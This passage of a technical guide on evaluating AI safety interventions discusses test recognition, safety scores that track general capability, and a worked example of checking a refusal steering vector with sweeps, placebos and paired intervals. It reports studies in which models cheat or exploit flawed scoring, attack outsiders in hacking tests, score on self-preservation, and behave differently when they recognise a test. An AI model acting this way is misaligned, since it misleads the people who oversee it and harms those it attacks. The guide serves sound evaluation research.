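That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering Qwen3-30B in either direction lowered its self-preservation score. The score was 33.2% without steering, 22.4% with steering in one direction, and 27.0% with steering in the opposite direction. If recognition controlled the behaviour, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The steering may simply have disrupted the model, or the differences may be noise, since this model's results varied a lot.

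*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) helps explain why the evidence conflicts. It compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often misidentified the purpose of the test.

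What a model thinks a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. In a hacking challenge, a model that thinks it is being tested on skill could see attacking an outsider as a clever solution, while one that thinks it is being tested on restraint would hold back. Counting both as "aware of the test" would hide that awareness can make an attack more likely in one case and less likely in the other.

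An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Adding the line cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs in Fable 5.2 but hardly changed it in the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Besides disclosing the test, the line hints at what the benchmark measures.

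Fable 5.2 also cheated only about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a wider set of such tasks. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does and is mainly better at spotting traps. This conclusion is based on only one ordinary task and a couple of days of work.

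#### Estimating behaviour without recognition

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test is an unreliable way to estimate *b*₀. It removes the most artificial scenarios, which may also be the most or least tempting, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample. It also keeps runs in which the model recognizes the test without saying so.

Heidari and colleagues looked for such silent recognition in six open-weight models. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary user prompts, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7 at the best layer. The models showed no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of their replies, and the classifier's score barely predicted which replies showed it (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the classifier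 may have picked up differences in style or topic instead of a belief about being tested. Neither the model's words nor this kind of classifier reliably measures recognition.

Suppressing test recognition by adjusting the model's activations can work when recognition drives the behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. Adjusting its activations during a test restored the behaviour it showed with real users. They could verify this because they had trained the difference into the model. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that, with an ordinary model, confirming that a measure of recognition is accurate requires the deployment data the developer was trying to do without.

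Developers can make tests more like deployment by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and has the new model continue them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests, but they can't cover situations that didn't come up in the earlier deployment.

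### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. A more capable model is less likely to mistake a question about killing a Python process for a threat, whatever safety training it has had. If a developer introduces new safety training along with a larger model, the improvement in the score may come entirely from the larger model.

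Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for this. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most:

capability score of model *i* = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

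Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *v*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The resulting score alone accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Among the examples the paper lists, it ranged from −7.56 for a small Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The last step is to rank the same models by capability and by safety and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Without ties, it is

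1 − 6 Σ *D*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *D*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, including two common measures of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training as with capability (79.8% and 61.5%).

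These correlations are approximate. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 62% would have a 95% interval of about 30% to 80%. That interval includes values below 40%, which Ren and colleagues call low. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The models are also old by current standards, and the correlations need updating as models change. *Safetywashing* recommends that new safety benchmarks report their own correlation with capability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis which found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models well. When models have nearly equal scores, their ranks depend largely on noise, so a benchmark's correlation with capability could fall even if the benchmark still measured the same thing.

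### What the correlation can and cannot prove

When safety scores correlate highly with capability, someone could predict much of a model's safety score without knowing anything about its safety training. The correlation doesn't show that capability caused the score, because developers tend to put more safety work into their newest and most capable models, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on safety. MT-Bench offers some evidence against that explanation, since its correlation with capability was still 64.2% among base models, which have not had the usual chat training. Some of the best base models also outscored many chat models.

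A high correlation between capability and safety scores also doesn't prove that a particular intervention failed. Suppose five models have capability scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 and safety scores of 40, 50, 55, 70 and 75, which gives a rank correlation of 1. If new training added 12 points to every model's safety score, all five models would have improved, but the correlation would still be 1.

To judge an intervention, the developer can compare a model with others of equal capability. The best-fitting line through the five models is

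safety = 58 + 4.5 × capability

Now the developer retrains the middle model, raising its capability from 0 to 2 and its safety score from 55 to 76. The line predicts a gain of 9 points from capability alone, so 12 of the 21 points gained are unexplained. The retrained model is 9 points above the line, while none of the original five is more than 3 points from it. This is reasonable evidence that the training did something beyond raising capability, though five models are too few to estimate the line precisely. If the safety score had risen only to 67, the model would be on the line, and the 12-point gain would be no evidence of such an effect.

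A low correlation with general capability is even less informative. Ren and colleagues caution that it is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero, and so might one that counts only refusals of harmful requests, because even a weak model can refuse everything.

### Capability as a route to safety

Users benefit when greater capability prevents harm. For example, a developer who switches to a model that better distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones has made a real improvement. Developers would be wrong to credit the safety method and expect it to help as much on a model that hasn't become more capable. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with research priorities, since work on problems that larger models solve anyway adds little.

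They note that more capable systems cause fewer accidents but can do more damage when someone uses them maliciously. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise recommend reporting capability and robust behaviour separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

Lack of ability can also make a model look safe. In AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The attack rate rose to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the increase, in which case GPT-5.5's zero attack rate was not evidence of restraint.

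## Tests of whether a setting works

A developer who has changed a setting and seen a measured rate move can find out what happened in seven steps:

1. Write down the claimed effect and how the setting should produce it.
2. Sweep the setting across its usable range.
3. Measure both kinds of error at every value.
4. Check that the quantity in the setting's name moved.
5. Compare the result with a placebo, a matched change without the supposed active ingredient.
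6. Compare it with the cheapest alternative at the same over-refusal rate.
7. Repeat the test with new random seeds and on new prompts.

Suppose a developer builds a steering vector from pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in whether the user means harm. The developer calls it the intent vector and hopes it will help the model tell harmful requests from benign ones.

### The claim and the sweep

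The developer states the claim before looking at the results, because almost any intervention changes something, and someone who sees the results first can usually find a change to call a success. Here the claim is that the vector raises *d'* by at least 0.2 because it makes refusals depend more on the user's purpose. A smaller rise would be weak evidence, since Laubrock saw changes of that size when he altered only the bias. The part about the user's purpose leads to a separate prediction, which step 4 can test.

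The developer tests the vector at five strengths on the same 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. An automatic scorer labels the replies, and people who don't know which strength produced each reply check a sample of the labels, in case the vector has only changed the wording that the scorer detects.

| Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
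| 0 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 85% | 13% | 2.16 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 90% | 16% | 2.28 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 93% | 24% | 2.18 | −0.38 |
| 8 | 95% | 37% | 1.98 | −0.66 |

At α = 4, harmful compliance has fallen from 20% to 10%, but over-refusal has also risen and *d'* has increased by only about 0.15, so it is less clear that the setting works. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would miss the rise in over-refusal and report a success.

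### Controllability as rank correlation

A sweep also shows whether the outcome consistently rises or falls as the setting increases. The Spearman correlation, which Ren and colleagues used to compare safety with capability, can measure this by comparing the ranks of the setting's values with the ranks of the outcomes. If five rising weights give outcomes of 2, 5, 4, 8 and 9, the outcomes rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, and the correlation is 0.9. Because the correlation depends only on order, it can be high even when most of the setting's effect occurs in one part of its range.

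In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard measures of a frontier can detect this kind of control. They trained three types of agent to play Tetris, MOBA (a battle game between two teams) and a Snake game with many competing snakes. The responsive agent received weights for three rewards and was meant to adjust its play to them. The other two were a plain PPO agent, which ignored the weights, and a version of the responsive agent that had no access to them. For each type of agent and each game, they trained 30 agents with different seeds and evaluated the best one in 30 batches of games. The responsive agent received a different set of weights in each batch.

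The table lists hypervolume and expected utility in the order responsive / plain PPO / weights hidden. The correlations are for the responsive agent.

| Game | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Correlation of each reward with its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 0.37 / 1.33 / 0.34 | 1.69 / 2.31 / 1.65 | Survival 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.02 / 1.17 / 0.31 | 1.97 / 1.99 / 1.76 | Food −0.16, remains −0.66, survival 0.96 |
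| Tetris | 0.43 / 0.13 / 0.12 | 5.82 / 5.68 / 5.71 | Combos 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

Plain PPO beat the responsive agent on both standard measures in MOBA and Snake, so a developer who relied on them would have picked an agent that nobody can adjust. Unresponsive agents don't always score well, since the one with hidden weights had the lowest hypervolume in every game. But the measures don't test whether an agent responds to its weights. Expected utility, for example, uses the agent's best outcome for each set of weights, even if the agent produced that outcome when given different weights.

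The rank correlations show strong control over all three rewards in Tetris, but almost none over destroying towers in MOBA. In Snake, putting more weight on eating the remains of other snakes made the agent eat less of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a flaw in the reward design. The cause may be that the weights add up to 1, so a higher weight on remains leaves less for survival, and a snake that dies early eats little. The three correlations in Snake average only 0.05, so reporting just the average would hide both the inverted response and the nearly perfect control over survival. The researchers describe one selected run per game, so it is unclear how many of the 30 training runs produced a controllable agent.

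*GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which agents allocate a simulated city's resources, uses a similar score from 0 to 1. On its three largest problems, the network design with the highest hypervolume followed the requested preferences least well. On one of them, that design had about four times the hypervolume of the simplest design but scored 0.67, while the simplest design scored 0.86.

Rank correlation can establish that a setting has an orderly effect, but the developer needs the error rates to judge whether the effect is large or beneficial. In the sweep of the intent vector, α has a correlation of exactly 1 with both refusals of harmful prompts and over-refusal. A vector that only moved the model along a fixed frontier would get the same scores, as would one that raised refusals from 80.0% to 80.4% in five steps.

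### The sampling error of *d'*

The intent vector's gain of 0.15 could be noise. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, examined the usual approximation for the variance that comes from testing a limited number of cases:

Var[z(*p*)] ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* · φ²)

Here *p* is a refusal rate, *N* is the number of prompts used to measure it, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(*p*). The variance of *d'* is the sum of this quantity for *H* and *FA*. With 500 prompts of each kind, an *H* of 80% contributes 0.0041 and an *FA* of 10% contributes 0.0058. The standard error of *d'* is therefore √0.0099, or about 0.10.

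The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times that of a single run, so its 95% margin is about ±0.28. At 10% over-refusal, a gap of 0.28 is equivalent to refusing 87% of harmful prompts instead of 80%. Narrowing the margin to ±0.10 would take about 3,800 prompts of each kind. The approximation works well with at least 50 to 100 cases per condition, but Miller recommends up to 1,000 when *d'* approaches 5.

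The criterion also affects how precisely *d'* can be estimated. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives an example with 14 signals and 14 non-signals. For an observer with a *d'* of about 1.1, the standard error of the estimate is 0.50 with a neutral criterion and 0.61 with one that produces far more "yes" answers. A setting that makes a model refuse nearly everything therefore makes its discrimination harder to measure.

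#### Using the same prompts in both runs

Hard prompts affect both runs, so part of the error cancels when the developer compares the runs prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two average scores as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · *r* · SE_A · SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two runs' scores on the same questions. The same reasoning applies approximately to *d'*. If *r* is 0.5 for both kinds of prompt, the margin shrinks from ±0.28 to ±0.20, and if *r* is 0.75, it shrinks to ±0.14. Without pairing, reaching ±0.14 would take four times as many prompts.

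Pairing helps more when the two runs are more similar. In tests of image classifiers, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% for digitally corrupted images but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images.

Resampling the prompts, as for the uncertainty band around two curves, avoids calculating *r*. Zhou resampled the building photographs this way and, as a check, also resampled whole earthquakes, because buildings hit by the same earthquake are not independent. Ten rewordings of one harmful request are not independent either. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller (2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

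With the intent vector at α = 4, the model refuses 55 harmful prompts it previously answered and answers 5 it previously refused. Among the benign prompts, it newly refuses 36 and newly answers 6. The 95% interval for the gain in *d'* is −0.13 to +0.43 if the runs are treated as independent, and −0.02 to +0.33 if they are paired.

This interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same. Cacioli recommends equivalence testing for such claims. The developer decides in advance how large a change would matter and concludes that no such change occurred only if the whole interval lies within that bound. With a bound of 0.2, the interval here is too wide to show whether discrimination changed by that much.

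### Whether the named quantity moved

An intervention can improve a score without doing what its name suggests. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to make a small Gemma model favour correct answers. The vector actually favoured whichever answer the model already considered more likely, whether or not it was correct. On questions the model usually gets right, it would therefore look like a setting for truthfulness.

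The right measurement depends on the setting. For a KL coefficient, the developer measures divergence from the reference model, and for a reward weight, the reward it applies to. For the intent vector, the developer writes 200 new pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's purpose, much as FLIPACT uses the same tool in two opposite situations. If the vector works as claimed, the gap between refusal rates on the harmful and benign versions should widen.

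Without the vector, the model refuses 60% of the harmful versions and 25% of the benign ones. With it, the rates are 72% and 37%. The gap is 35 points both times, so the vector makes the model refuse more requests on these topics without making refusals depend more on the purpose of the request.

### Choosing a placebo

A placebo shows how much of an effect comes from intervening at all. The usual placebo for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length, but Dong and colleagues found this to be a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides further evidence of this from tests of vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54 and a random one scored 0.18,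 but three vectors with a meaningful structure of their own scored 0.61 to 0.67. If the random vector had been the only comparison, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the task.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A vector for one concept must make that concept more likely relative to a rival, the rival's vector must do the reverse, and random vectors must do neither. The paper also scales every vector to the same fraction of the model's typical activation size, so that all the interventions are equally strong.

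The right placebo depends on the setting. To test a reminder in a prompt, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with a placebo of about the same length that contained only general instructions, such as to consider both groups and format the answer properly. The placebo had smaller or less consistent effects on the model's internal features, so length alone did not explain the real reminder's effects.

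In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small model on harmful medical advice and a placebo copy on correct advice, with identical settings. On 93 prompts about emergencies, the first copy recommended urgent care less often than the original model, and the 95% interval for the drop was 8.6 to 29.0 points. The interval for the placebo's change was −4.3 to +18.3 points. Training on medical text in general doesn't explain the drop, but the placebo's interval is too wide to show that it had no effect. Comparing the two copies directly is more informative than comparing each with the original.

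The developer compares the intent vector with two placebo vectors of the same length. A random vector leaves the refusal rates at 81% and 11%. A vector built the same way as the intent vector, but from pairs that differ only in how formally the user writes, raises them to 88% and 15%. The formality vector therefore reproduces nearly all of the intent vector's effect without any information about intent.

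### The cheapest alternative at a matched operating point

A method that takes more resources should do better than one that takes fewer. The comparison is fairest at the same over-refusal rate, because unequal variances can distort *d'* when the criteria differ. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* analysed 11 datasets from human perception experiments. The ordinary *d'* averaged 36% higher than a measure that allowed for unequal variances, and the excess was larger for people who said "yes" less readily.

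The simplest alternative to the intent vector is an instruction in the system prompt to refuse when in doubt. The developer tries several wordings until one gives 16% over-refusal, the same as the vector at α = 4. If no wording comes close enough, the developer can switch at random between a stricter and a looser one.

The chosen sentence makes the model refuse 89% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the vector, a difference of five prompts out of 500. Both beat random refusal, which would reach 81%.

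### New seeds and new prompts

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise that repeating a test can reduce. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different replies to the same prompt, and data noise comes from the choice of prompts. Averaging several replies per prompt reduces the first kind but not the second. Running the same 1,000 prompts with many seeds can therefore produce a stable result that holds only for those prompts.

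Wang found that when researchers compare models on the same questions, prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) is usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions), so averaging over several answers per question is worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over several answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

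Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several replies to each prompt, as Miller explains in a 2024 paper. A lower temperature changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation between replies into variation between prompts, which averaging replies cannot remove. If the setting acts during training, the developer also has to repeat the training with different seeds.

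New prompts are especially important if the developer used the old ones to choose the setting's value. In *PRISM*, a study of steering and harmful tool use, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) divided 108 scenarios into four groups, using 35 to build the vectors, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept related requests and all their translations in the same group, so the final test contained no close copies of earlier material.

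The developer of the intent vector chose α = 4 because it gave the highest of five noisy *d'* values. Five seeds on the original prompts give gains between 0.12 and 0.17. The developer then collects 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts from another source and samples five replies to each. Refusals of harmful prompts rise from 74% to 85%, and over-refusal rises from 14% to 23%. The gain in *d'* is only 0.05, with a paired 95% interval of −0.08 to +0.18. The whole interval is within the bound of 0.2, so the developer can reject the original claim.

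The vector controls how readily the model refuses, and that effect carried over to the new prompts. A developer who wants more refusals could use it, but the one-sentence prompt has almost the same effect without requiring access to the model's internals.

### Which test exposes which illusion

The intent vector combined two forms of illusory control, a trade-off and a misleading name. The table covers all the forms, including those involving test recognition and general capability.

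| What really happened | Test that exposes it | What would count as a real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The model moved along a trade-off | Both error rates, compared with the cheapest alternative at equal over-refusal | More harmful requests refused at the same over-refusal |
| The setting changed something other than its stated target | Direct measurement of the target, and a placebo built in the same way | The target moves as predicted, and moves much less under the placebo |
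| The change was noise | Paired interval on new prompts, with several replies to each | An interval that excludes zero and changes too small to matter |
| Only the measurement changed | Labels from people who don't know the setting | The same change in their labels |
| The model recognised the test | Replays of real conversations | A similar gain where the model has few signs of a test |
| The model became more capable in general | Comparison with other models of equal capability | A safety score clearly above theirs |
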